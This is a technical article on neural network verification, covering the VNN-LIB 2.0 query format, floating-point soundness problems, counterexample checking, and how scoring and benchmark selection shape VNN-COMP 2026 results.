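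### What a query can ask

Under the formal semantics of version 2.0, a query is satisfiable if some choice of values for all declared inputs makes every assertion true. The networks in the ONNX files determine the hidden values and outputs from those inputs.

Several kinds of claim fall outside this question, some because of its form and some because the assertions contain only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

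A property might require that, for every approach of another aircraft, some turn rate avoids a collision. A violation is then an approach for which every turn rate fails. A VNN-LIB query can be used to search for an approach, but its assertions cannot express "every turn rate". Logicians call this combination of "every" and "some" quantifier alternation.

If the choice is among a few options, the author can write them all out. With the five kinds of ACAS Xu advice, the violation is "the first fails, and the second fails", and so on, in five assertions. For a continuous choice, the author can supply a rule that makes the choice and verify the rule. Take the claim that for every target t between 0 and 1, some input gives the small network a score y0 = t. A simple rule is to use the input (t, 0). With X[0] in the role of t, the violation is

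```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[1] 0.0))
(assert (!= Y[0] X[0]))
```

This is unsat because ReLU(t − 0) equals t, so the claim is true. A sat answer would show only that this rule fails, and another might still work. A controller is such a rule because it picks an action for every state, so the safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark need no alternation.

A VNN-LIB query cannot express whether a network misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand inputs, because the query is sat whether one input violates the property or nearly all of them do. When a network has few inputs, one can split the region into pieces and add up the probabilities of the pieces where the property is proved. At radius 0.2 around (0.6, 0.2), the small network's query is sat. If we cut the box into quarters, the property holds in three of them and fails somewhere in the fourth, so the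 network is right with a probability of at least 75 percent if all points in the box are equally likely. The true figure is just under 97 percent, because the violations fill only a small triangle in one corner, and smaller pieces would bring the bound closer to it. This method is impractical for photographs because they have thousands of inputs. Statistical methods like NNV's can handle them, but a VNN-LIB file cannot specify the permitted error rate.

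**Unlimited time.** Manzanas Lopez (2022) described VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP as complementary, one for single networks and one for closed loops. Version 2.0 blurs this division a little. Suppose that a controller receives the state A and returns the action U, and that the next state is 0.5·A + U, as in the one-dimensional example. A second copy of the controller can then take its input B from

```
(assert (== B[0] (+ (* 0.5 A[0]) U[0])))
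```

The query contains the equation of motion, and the ONNX file contains only the controller. Each additional time step requires another copy of the controller. Proving this way that a car never comes within 5 metres of the one ahead, however long it drives, would require infinitely many copies, so that property still needs a Lyapunov function or a safety certificate.

**Functions other than polynomials.** The assertions have no sine, exponential or division, but some properties that seem to need them can be rewritten without them. A two-class classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with exponentials, but "class 0 gets at least 90 percent" is equivalent to "y0 − y1 is at least ln 9", a linear constraint that can be written with a rounded constant (about 2.197). Similarly, "output divided by speed is at most 2" becomes "output is at most twice the speed", as long as the speed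 is positive.

No such trick works for the sines in ml4acopf, but version 2.0 offers a cleaner way than building them into the network. A specification can declare a second network whose ONNX file contains only a sine, and assert that its input equals the angle the first network predicts. This leaves the deployed file unchanged. It is unclear whether current verifiers could handle this, and no benchmark with a published description uses this approach.

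**Concepts.** A query cannot express "pedestrian" in the rule "the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in front of it", because the network's input is a list of pixel values. Whoever writes the query has to replace "pedestrian" with arithmetic, such as a range around each pixel value in a photograph of a pedestrian, or the set of images a generator network can produce.

With version 2.0, an author can also declare a pedestrian detector next to the controller, feed both the same image, and ask for an image on which the detector's score is above 0.9 and the controller does not brake. An unsat answer would show that the controller brakes whenever the detector's score is above 0.9. It would not cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses, and if the two networks were trained on the same photographs, they may well miss the same people. A sat answer is more likely, and the image would probably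 look like noise. Each replacement can be useful, but a person has to judge how well it matches the word, because no verifier can check that.

Roy and colleagues mention proposals to extend the format with support for network derivatives, which would allow limits on how steeply an output can change, and with a standard way to write proofs. A limit on steepness can already be expressed with two copies of the network. A violation is then a pair of inputs between which the output changes by more than the limit times the distance between them.

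### Vehicle and other languages above the format

Few people would want to write these files by hand, and Roy and colleagues expect other programs to produce them. They cite Vehicle, CAISAR and DNNV as examples of such higher-level tools. In Vehicle, the robustness property of the small network looks like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x .
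  x ! 0 >= 0.5 and x ! 0 <= 0.7 and
  x ! 1 >= 0.1 and x ! 1 <= 0.3
  => f x ! 0 > f x ! 1
```

The exclamation mark selects an element, and the arrow `=>` means "implies". The text states the property itself, whereas a VNN-LIB file describes its violation. Vehicle negates the property, writes the queries, runs the verifier and works out from the answers whether the property is true. It also accepts "there is an input with a score of at least 0.75", which is true if the verifier returns sat, so the user doesn't have to keep track of what each answer means.

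A specification can also refer to a dataset, so that a few lines state robustness for every image in a file.

Vehicle stores its results with a hash of each network and dataset file, and a later check fails if any file has changed. Vehicle can write queries in VNN-LIB or for the verifier Marabou, but its `verify` command supports only Marabou. A user who prefers α,β-CROWN has to run it separately.

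Vehicle is a friendlier language than VNN-LIB, but it still has the limits of the underlying queries. Its type checker rejects "for every y there is an x with f(x) = y", even when the claim is written with a double negation. This is more helpful than VNN-LIB, which cannot express the claim at all, so a user may write a simplified version without noticing that it means something different. Vehicle's arithmetic is narrower than that of VNN-LIB 2.0, since it does not allow a product of two unknown quantities, such as x·x or x·y. A VNN-LIB 2.0 file can contain the braking rule with its squared speed, but a designer who works in Vehicle would have to write that file by hand or move the square into the network.

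## When "proven" is not a proof: numerical error and wrong answers

An unsat answer usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the proof. Version 2.0's `real` type makes the assumption of exact arithmetic explicit but doesn't remove this difference. Some programs also answer unsat without a proof, because of a bug or because they only sampled the network. The competition credits an unsat answer in all these cases unless another tool finds a counterexample.

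### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual type in neural networks, keeps only about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at the same time.

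Errors this small matter only when a property barely holds. The small network's decision at (0.6, 0.2) first fails at radius 0.15. At radius 0.149999999, the worst corner of the box is x0 = 0.450000001, x1 = 0.349999999. Class 0 still wins there by two billionths, so the query is unsat. In 32 bits, these coordinates round to about 0.449999988 and 0.349999994. At the rounded point, y0 is 0.099999994, which is less than the 32-bit version of the constant 0.1 (0.100000001), so class 1 wins. A program that stores the bounds in 32 bits would report a counterexample that lies just outside the box in the file.

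At radius 0.1 the margin is 0.1, far larger than the rounding error in such a small network. But an attacker can look for inputs where the margin is tiny.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 32 test images from each collection that the verifier had proved robust and dimmed each one until the verifier could barely prove it robust. They then searched near the point where the correct class had its smallest lead, changing pixels by no more than 0.0000002 at a time. They repeated the search for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the supposedly safe region that the running network misclassified. A fast convolution method with larger rounding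 errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

The dimmed images were chosen to lie on the boundary, so this result does not mean that a quarter of all proofs are wrong. The linear-bound verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the dimmed ones. Its loose bounds left a safety margin. Branch and bound reduces that margin, since it can prove properties that hold only narrowly. When Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they made CROWN give wrong answers too.

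Verifying radius 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee that the claim is correct, because a network can amplify a rounding error by any factor. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would be slow, and the proof would hold only for a network that also uses exact arithmetic. A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but those bounds cover the deployed network only if they account for how that network does its arithmetic. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem if the steps between permitted values are larger than any possible error.

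### The same network on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They proved that standard interval bounds can be theoretically sound and still miss an output of the deployed network, because the network may add its numbers in a different order than the verifier does.

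They then altered an MNIST classifier so that it misbehaved only at a certain numerical precision or order of addition, and tested ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks. Several used β-CROWN, one of the methods in the competition's winner. Each set-up missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks. The effect of the environment was clearest in a network whose hidden behaviour all ten detected. On the same graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11 percent when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten.

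Somebody has to build such a network on purpose, so the result has little bearing on networks from honest developers, but it matters to a buyer who uses a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues also proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed network always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding. A verifier would therefore need a detailed description of the machine on which the network will run, and neither an ONNX file nor a VNN-LIB query contains one.

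The developers of PyRAT, a 2026 entrant, claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs. They ran it on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all its latest answers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of continuing research on certifying networks as they actually run, in floating-point arithmetic.

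### Checking a counterexample

The organisers also have to deal with rounding when they check a sat answer. In 2025 and 2026 they ignored the outputs a tool reported and ran the network on the tool's reported input with ONNX Runtime. Before 2026 they also accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance.

A tolerance can change the answer to a query. At radius 0.14999, the small network's worst corner is (0.45001, 0.34999), where y0 is 0.10002 and y1 is 0.1. Class 0 has the highest score everywhere in the box, so the query is unsat. If the checker allows an error of 0.0001 in the output constraint, "y0 is at most y1" becomes "y0 is at most y1 + 0.0001". The corner satisfies this, so the query becomes sat. The same happens at every radius from 0.14995 up to 0.15.

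A tolerance on the inputs has a similar effect. The point (0.45, 0.35) lies only 0.00001 outside the box, and the two scores are equal there, which counts as a violation. So one verifier could prove the original property, another could refute the relaxed one, and the organisers could count both answers as correct.

In 2026 the VNN-COMP organizers removed the tolerance for inputs, so a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints in the property file exactly. They then run the network on that input with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered unsat receives a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample is not penalized, but neither are the tools that answered unsat.

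At radius 0.14999, the checker would now reject (0.45, 0.35). It would tolerate (0.45002, 0.34998), which lies inside the box and misses the violation by 0.00004. Another tool that answered unsat would keep its points.

Ladner and colleagues write both that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score and that such near misses received full points. The 17th counterexample credited on the cruise control benchmark suggests that near misses did earn points.

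The effect of the tolerance also depends on the scale of the outputs. If the small network multiplied both scores by 1,000, it would make the same decisions, but the miss of 0.00004 would become 0.04, and the organisers would reject the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and an input very close to the boundary may still fall on either side.

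### What a guess is worth

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Without a counterexample a tool cannot usefully guess sat, but it can guess unsat. If p is the probability that the property is true, and some other tool always finds the counterexample when it is false, the expected score is

```
10*p - 150*(1 - p) = 160*p - 150
```

This is positive when p is above 150/160, or 93.75 percent. With a lower p, "unknown" is the better answer.

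But the other tools often fail to find a counterexample, and then the organisers credit the false unsat as correct. If q is the probability that another tool finds a valid counterexample to a false property, the expected score becomes

```
10 - 160*q*(1 - p)
```

For q = 1 this is the formula above. For q = 0.5, a guess has a positive expected score when p is above 87.5 percent, and for q = 0.1 when p is above 37.5 percent. If q is below 6.25 percent, the expected score is positive even when the property is almost certainly false.

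In the 2026 regular track, a program that answered unsat every time would have scored about 475 points, more than SobolBox and Agate and slightly less than nnenum's 489. No tool found a counterexample on ViT, VGGNet16, YOLO or NN4Sys, so the program would have got full marks on all four. On LinearizeNN it would have given one wrong answer among 60 and kept 440 of 600 points. It would have scored almost nothing on the remaining benchmarks. The organisers scale each benchmark to 100 and count a negative total as zero, so wrong answers on one benchmark cannot reduce the score from another. The penalty for wrong answers therefore deters guessing on benchmarks with many known counterexamples, but not on those where no tool finds one.

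### Answers based on samples

The rules don't require a proof. SobolBox, whose developer calls its unsat answers unsound, received credit for 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu and 59 on LinearizeNN.

SobolBox's two penalties on cGAN were probably for false unsat answers. If so, about 1 percent of its unsat answers were known to be wrong, well below the 6.25 percent error rate at which guessing unsat no longer raises the score. If SobolBox had submitted only its counterexamples, it would have scored about 277 instead of 451. The rules therefore reward a careful sampler for answering unsat without a proof.

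The probabilistic guarantees of NNV and its Python successor n2v come from conformal prediction. In its simplest form, a tool draws 999 random inputs from the box and records the lowest margin by which the correct class wins. If it then draws another input in the same way, the chance that its margin is lower than all the others is 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network, however large, because it depends only on all 1,000 inputs being drawn in the same way.

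A competition query is unsat only if the box contains no counterexamples. At radius 0.151 the small network has counterexamples, but they fill only about 0.002 percent of the box, so a random sample of 999 points misses them about 98 percent of the time. The probability that a random input fails is below 1 in 1,000, but unsat is still the wrong answer. That low probability is little comfort where an attacker might search for the failure.

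Neither NNV nor n2v received a penalty in the regular track. The published results do not show which of NNV's 1,028 and n2v's 632 unsat answers came from conformal prediction, so readers cannot separate the proofs from the statistical claims.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas and encoded each as a network. Half of the formulas can be made true by some assignment of true and false to their variables and the rest cannot, so the correct answers are known in advance. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. A clause such as "a or b or not c" is true if at least one of its three parts is true.

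The networks have one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. An encoding with these numbers could look like this, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
clause "a or b or not c":   ReLU(c - a - b)          1 if false, 0 if true
a must be 0 or 1:           ReLU(a) - ReLU(2*a - 1)  0 at both, positive between

y1 = 1 - (sum over all clauses)
y2 = sum over all variables

query: every variable between 0 and 1,  y1 >= 1,  y2 <= 0
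```

A query is sat if some choice of values makes the formula true, and that choice is the counterexample. In this encoding, y1 is never above 1 and y2 is never below 0, so every counterexample lies exactly on the limit. A rounding error that turns 1 into 0.9999999 is then enough to produce a false unsat.

This may explain SuperSimple's results on SAT ReLU, where it received 14 penalties and credit for 31 unsat answers. SuperSimple never splits, and in the encoding above, linear bounds without splitting cannot prove any formula unsatisfiable, because they still allow a solution with every variable at one half. If Manino's networks use a similar encoding, many of the 31 credited answers may be accidental, like the 14 wrong ones.

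SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, hides counterexamples where the usual searches fail to find them. The idea comes from a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues. A simple function shows how hiding can work:

```
h = ReLU(1 - 1000*|x - 0.7|)
```

For x between 0 and 1, h is positive between 0.699 and 0.701 and zero elsewhere. A gradient search that starts outside this interval has no slope to follow, while sound bounds include the spike because they cover every x. The benchmark's networks are larger, with about 12,000 inputs, and its proposers do not describe this construction.

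The benchmark has 60 instances. No tool received credit for more than 14 proofs, and α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, so probably 14 of the properties are true and 46 are false. SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexample to any of the 46. The table gives the results on both benchmarks and the number of errors the organisers counted in the whole regular track.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: proven / refuted / errors | SoundnessBench: proven / refuted / errors | All errors |
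|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 45 / 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 8 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 / 50 / 0 | none | 0 |
| CORA | 50 / 49 / 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Bright | 50 / 50 / 0 | did not enter | 0 |
| n2v | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 14 / 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 | 14 |
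| ACT | 1 / 50 / 0 | did not enter | 10 |
| nnenum | 3 / 28 / 0 | did not enter | 58 |
| SobolBox | 0 / 49 / 0 | did not enter | 2 |
| Agate | 1 / 0 / 42 | did not enter | 955 |

The winner's only error of the year was on its own team's SoundnessBench. Tools can skip this benchmark, and SobolBox and ACT both did. A tool that fails on it also loses little, because a negative total counts as zero. NeuralSAT ended with minus 930 points there and got the same score as a tool that had not entered.

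### What the 1,135 errors were

Most of the 1,135 errors that the organisers counted in the regular track were not false proofs. The count includes sat answers without a valid counterexample, and 955 of the errors came from Agate, where a late bug had made the counterexamples invalid.

The remaining 180 are harder to interpret. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on safeNLP, which turned 9,630 points into minus 3,270. Counterexamples on that benchmark are easy to find, so a strong verifier is unlikely to have claimed to prove 86 false properties there. The stricter input check is a more likely cause. A counterexample on the edge of an input box can fall just outside it when a program rounds to 32 bits. The team may not have adapted its code to the new rule, since Ladner and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT that Kaulen and colleagues listed for 2025. The published totals are not enough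 to confirm this explanation.

At least two of ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu must be invalid counterexamples. The benchmark has 47 false properties and ACT correctly refuted 46 of them, so at most one error can be a false proof. ACT's seven penalties on the distribution-shift benchmark are more consistent with false proofs than with invalid counterexamples.

The count also misses every false unsat for which nobody found a counterexample. A zero in the table means that no other tool caught an error. That is stronger evidence of soundness for PyRAT and Vibecheck, which were tested on SoundnessBench, than for Bright, which was not.

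ACT's developers use another check that needs no counterexample. Their program runs the network on sample inputs and compares the value at each point in the network with the range the verifier computed for it. For the small network at radius 0.14, the range for y0 is 0.12 to 0.68, so a run that gives 0.11 would expose a bug even if the final answer was right.

### Proof certificates

A proof certificate would let others check an unsat answer, as a counterexample lets them check a sat answer. The verifier would output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

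For the small network at radius 0.14, a complete certificate takes two cases. It assumes that a violation exists, so that y0 is at most y1, and derives a contradiction from each:

```
Case A: the ReLU inside y1 returns zero, so y1 = 0.1
   y0 >= x0 - x1 >= 0.46 - 0.34 = 0.12
   y0 <= y1 = 0.1                               contradiction

Case B: the ReLU inside y1 is active, so y1 = x0 + x1 - 0.9
   x0 - x1 <= y0 <= y1 = x0 + x1 - 0.9
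   therefore x1 >= 0.45, but x1 <= 0.34         contradiction
```

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right, but it does not need to check how the verifier chose the split. This works for ReLU networks in general, because fixing each ReLU as active or inactive leaves only linear inequalities. If those inequalities have no solution, one can always multiply each by a suitable number and add them up to get a false statement such as 0.12 ≤ 0.1. The certificate is a list of cases with the multipliers for each. The checker can do the sums in exact arithmetic even if the verifier found the multipliers in 32-bit arithmetic.

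The verifier has to save multipliers for each case, and a proof for an image network may split into a very large number of cases.

Ladner and colleagues cite three works on producing such proofs. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published the earliest in 2022. In 2025, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, including two of the competition's organisers, published a method based on abstraction. The most recent, from 2026, is by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team with Matthew Dwyer, and covers both generating and checking proofs. There is still no common file format for proofs.

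Certificates would also make it matter less who or what wrote the verifier, because a reader would need to trust only the checker. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it finished second with no errors counted against it. A reader who distrusts machine-written code has little more reason to trust a large verifier written by hand.

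For future editions, the organisers plan to explore using the known answers to benchmarks like SAT ReLU as ground truth, so that a verifier would lose points for a false unsat even if no other tool finds the counterexample. Their ideas also include a more rigorous evaluation of soundness. Requiring a proof with every unsat answer is a longer-term goal, for which they give no date.

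## What a higher score does and does not show

A high score can mean little to users even if every answer behind it is correct. α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2026 with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points, and took all 600 points in the extended track. It is tempting to conclude that higher scores mean the field can prove more of what users need. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The benchmarks reflect what users need.
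- The choice of instances within each benchmark does not distort the result.
- Scores are comparable across benchmarks and years.
- A tool that does well in the competition also does well on new problems.

The table shows the 2026 ranking as Ladner and colleagues report it. The instance counts are for the regular track, which has 3,373 instances.

| Place | Tool | Regular track score | Instances settled | Extended track score |
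|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 600.0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 574.0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 478.0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | – |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 271.3 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 158.0 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 178.0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
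| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | – |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | – |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | – |

### Who proposes the benchmarks

Anyone may propose a benchmark, but many proposers also write verifiers. Teams with a tool in the 2026 competition proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Seven came from the α,β-CROWN team: NN4Sys (with two outside collaborators), ViT, LSNC-ReLU, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO and SoundnessBench. Together these seven contain 1,006 instances, or 30 percent of the track. Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook, which entered Vibecheck and nnenum, proposed three more.

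A team that proposes a benchmark knows the networks before its rivals do, and can choose operations that its own tool supports. But this does not appear to have decided first place. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 643.9 on the seven benchmarks its own team proposed, and Vibecheck scored 646.1. α,β-CROWN's lead came entirely from the other 17 benchmarks, where it scored a perfect 1,700 and Vibecheck scored 1,632.5.

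The tools in third and fourth place did much worse on the winner's seven benchmarks than on the rest. PyRAT averaged 54 points on the seven and 84 on the rest, and NeuralSAT averaged 50 and 81. The seven may be harder, or they may suit the methods that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck share, but the scores don't show which.

The α,β-CROWN team says it proposed the ViT and YOLO benchmarks to push verifiers towards transformers and object detectors. This is a good reason to propose a benchmark, but the choice reflects what researchers want to verify next, which may differ from what a user needs now.

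Collins Aerospace is the clearest case of a user stating a need. It proposed its remaining-useful-life networks as a benchmark to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Its engineers want certification authorities to approve products that contain neural networks, which requires showing that the networks have no unintended functions. A high score on this benchmark therefore corresponds to something a company has asked for, and seven tools settled all 62 instances.

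The other benchmark with the company's name is much less informative. Its network takes 1.2 million inputs and has 1.8 million weights. It has only six instances, with an hour allowed for each. Four tools found counterexamples to all six, so the results do not show whether verifiers can prove a property at this scale. Together, the two benchmarks make up 68 of the competition's 3,618 instances, less than 2 percent.

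### The vote

The tool teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 every benchmark got at least one vote, so none was excluded, but the vote still decided which results count towards the main ranking.

Teams have reason to vote for benchmarks that their tools can read, so a user's problem that needs an unusual operation or a new kind of property will tend to stay in the extended track. That track includes all four benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, as well as the large Collins network.

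The vote also lets a small team compete on problems that most tools accept, and benchmarks can move up as tools improve, as seven did in 2026. The organisers hope that wide adoption of the new format will encourage people to propose more difficult benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues do not publish the votes, so outsiders cannot check whether teams favour their own proposals.

### Six hours per benchmark

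The time limits of all instances in a benchmark can total at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. A proposer can divide this time among many short instances or a few long ones. safeNLP has 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each, the traffic sign benchmark has 45 with a limit of 480 seconds, and the large Collins benchmark has six with a limit of one hour.

The time budget rules out some questions. A benchmark that covered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would have about two seconds for each, and a proof that takes a day cannot appear at all. The competition therefore measures what verifiers can do quickly. A user with more time could prove more, and an aircraft manufacturer might wait a day, or even a month, for a proof that it needs only once.

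The organisers give cost as their reason. Running all 30 benchmarks to their time limits takes 147.5 hours per tool, so 13 tools could use up to 80 days of rented machine time. In 2026 they published their evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers first, and they say this will make it easier to move away from Amazon's machines.

Some proposers also want short time limits. The CORA team argues that verification times of several days are hard to justify in practice. That depends on the user. A company that retrains its network every night needs fast proofs, but one that certifies a network for ten years of service can wait longer.

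### Images removed before the competition

Proposers often discard easy instances before they draw the final set. For ViT, the α,β-CROWN team ran a gradient attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on the CIFAR-10 test images and removed every image for which it found a counterexample. It also removed the images that a basic linear-bound method could prove robust. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of the two networks. For CIFAR-100, the team removed only the images that were easy to prove robust and kept some images with counterexamples.

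Instances are filtered because, if most took a second to settle, nearly every tool would settle them, and the benchmark would not separate good tools from weak ones.

A benchmark that filters out easy instances understates how much a user could prove. α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances undecided. Another 33 had counterexamples, so it left 24 percent of the other 167 undecided. On the medium-sized network, a quick attack and a quick proof both fail on only about 11 percent of all test images. If the verifier failed on 24 percent of those, it would leave about 3 percent of all test images undecided. This estimate is rough because the 40 undecided instances come from two networks.

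The choice of filter can also affect scores. CIFAR-100 was filtered with CROWN, the linear-bound method that α,β-CROWN is based on. This filter removes images that CROWN can prove and keeps images that a different method might prove easily. If anything, this should help tools that compute their bounds differently, such as PyRAT, which uses zonotopes. But PyRAT proved 88 CIFAR-100 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so there is no sign that the filter helped PyRAT much.

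Removing the images with known counterexamples also makes false proofs harder to expose, as with ACT's 200 claimed proofs on ViT.

### ReluSplitter: making solved instances hard again

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many existing benchmarks are now too easy or too hard to be useful. Their program, ReluSplitter, takes a network and a property and produces a second network that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

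It does this by attacking stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable if its argument stays on one side of zero over the whole input region, so that a verifier can treat it as linear. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

```
f = ReLU(x + 1) - x
```

The argument x + 1 is always positive, so the neuron is stable and f equals 1 everywhere. Linear bounds prove a property such as "f is above 0.9" immediately.

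The following identity, which holds for every x, shows one way to make the network harder:

```
x + 1 = 1.5 + ReLU(x - 0.5) - ReLU(0.5 - x)
```

If the right-hand side replaces x + 1, f is still 1 everywhere. But the two new neurons both switch at x = 0.5, in the middle of the region, so neither is stable. A verifier has to enclose each one between straight lines, and the best lower bound it can get for f this way is 0.75, so it can no longer prove the property without splitting. One split at x = 0.5 is enough here, but every neuron rewritten like this adds choices to the search.

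The 2026 benchmark applies ReluSplitter to selected instances from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks, and the harder versions get three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances. NeuralSAT, which Nguyen co-develops, settled 108, and PyRAT settled 94. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs. This difference is expected, because ReluSplitter makes the proofs harder but leaves the counterexamples unchanged.

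Nobody would deploy a network written this way, so the benchmark's difficulty is artificial. Developers could also program a verifier to detect such pairs of neurons and merge them again, which would raise its score without helping anyone whose network contains no such pairs.

### SuperSimple: a baseline for finding easy benchmarks

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that can no longer show progress. He reasons that a benchmark is largely solved if a gradient search and linear bounds without any splitting settle almost every instance. SuperSimple also gives an idea of what someone without expert knowledge or a graphics processor could achieve. In the regular track it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46 percent.

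| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | Most settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| CORA | 180 | 147 | 152 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 823 | 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 52 | 120 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 17 | 68 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 | 59 |
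| Challenging certified training | 60 | 11 | 38 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 160 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| YOLO | 72 | 8 | 66 |

By Kaulen's criterion, MalBeWare is the clearest candidate for retirement. The CORA benchmark is also close to being a candidate, but for a different reason. No tool can solve its 28 remaining instances, so the best verifier is only five instances ahead of the baseline.

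The SuperSimple baseline does not detect benchmarks that are easy only for tools that split, such as LinearizeNN. A second baseline with simple input splitting would detect them. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both have 100 points on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so more than half of the benchmarks do not separate the top two tools.

### Points that depend on the best tool

The organisers turn the points on each benchmark into a score between 0 and 100:

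```
score = 100 * (points of this tool) / (most points of any tool)
```

The total score is the sum over all benchmarks, which gives each the same weight regardless of its number of instances, as the organisers intend. Without equal weighting, safeNLP would supply almost a third of all points.

Because benchmarks are weighted equally, individual instances count very differently toward the score. The 12 control problems in cersyve count as much in total as the 1,080 sentence problems in safeNLP, so each cersyve answer earns 8.3 points and each safeNLP answer earns 0.09. A team with limited time would gain more from solving one more control problem than 80 more sentence problems.

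The ranking depends on how results are weighted. Bright came seventh by score but would have come fifth by number of instances settled. It entered only 11 benchmarks, averaging 91 points on them, while NNV earned more points in total by entering more benchmarks. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues considered a second scoring scheme that would have swapped the places of NNV and nnenum.

Small benchmarks can also account for much of the gap between tools' scores. Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN, and 38.9 of those points come from the traffic sign benchmark, which uses only nine images.

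A tool can score 100 on a benchmark without solving all of it. α,β-CROWN got 100 for settling 38 of the 60 challenging-certified-training instances, because no tool settled more. A tool can also lose points because of another tool's result. α,β-CROWN settled more ViT instances than any tool except ACT but scored only 61.5, because ACT claimed to have proved all 200. If the organisers had disregarded ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN would have finished with about 2,382 points and Vibecheck with about 2,313, and the order of the tools would have stayed the same.

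### No fixed set from year to year

Normalisation makes it hard to compare scores between years. A tool that settles 60 of 100 instances scores 100 if no other tool does better. If a rival settles 80 of the same instances the next year, the first tool drops to 75 even though it still settles 60. If every tool settled twice as many instances as the year before, every score would stay the same.

The total also depends on the number of benchmarks. The regular track had 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum rose from 1,600 to 2,400 points. A tool with the same average score per benchmark in both years would have a 50 percent higher total in 2026.

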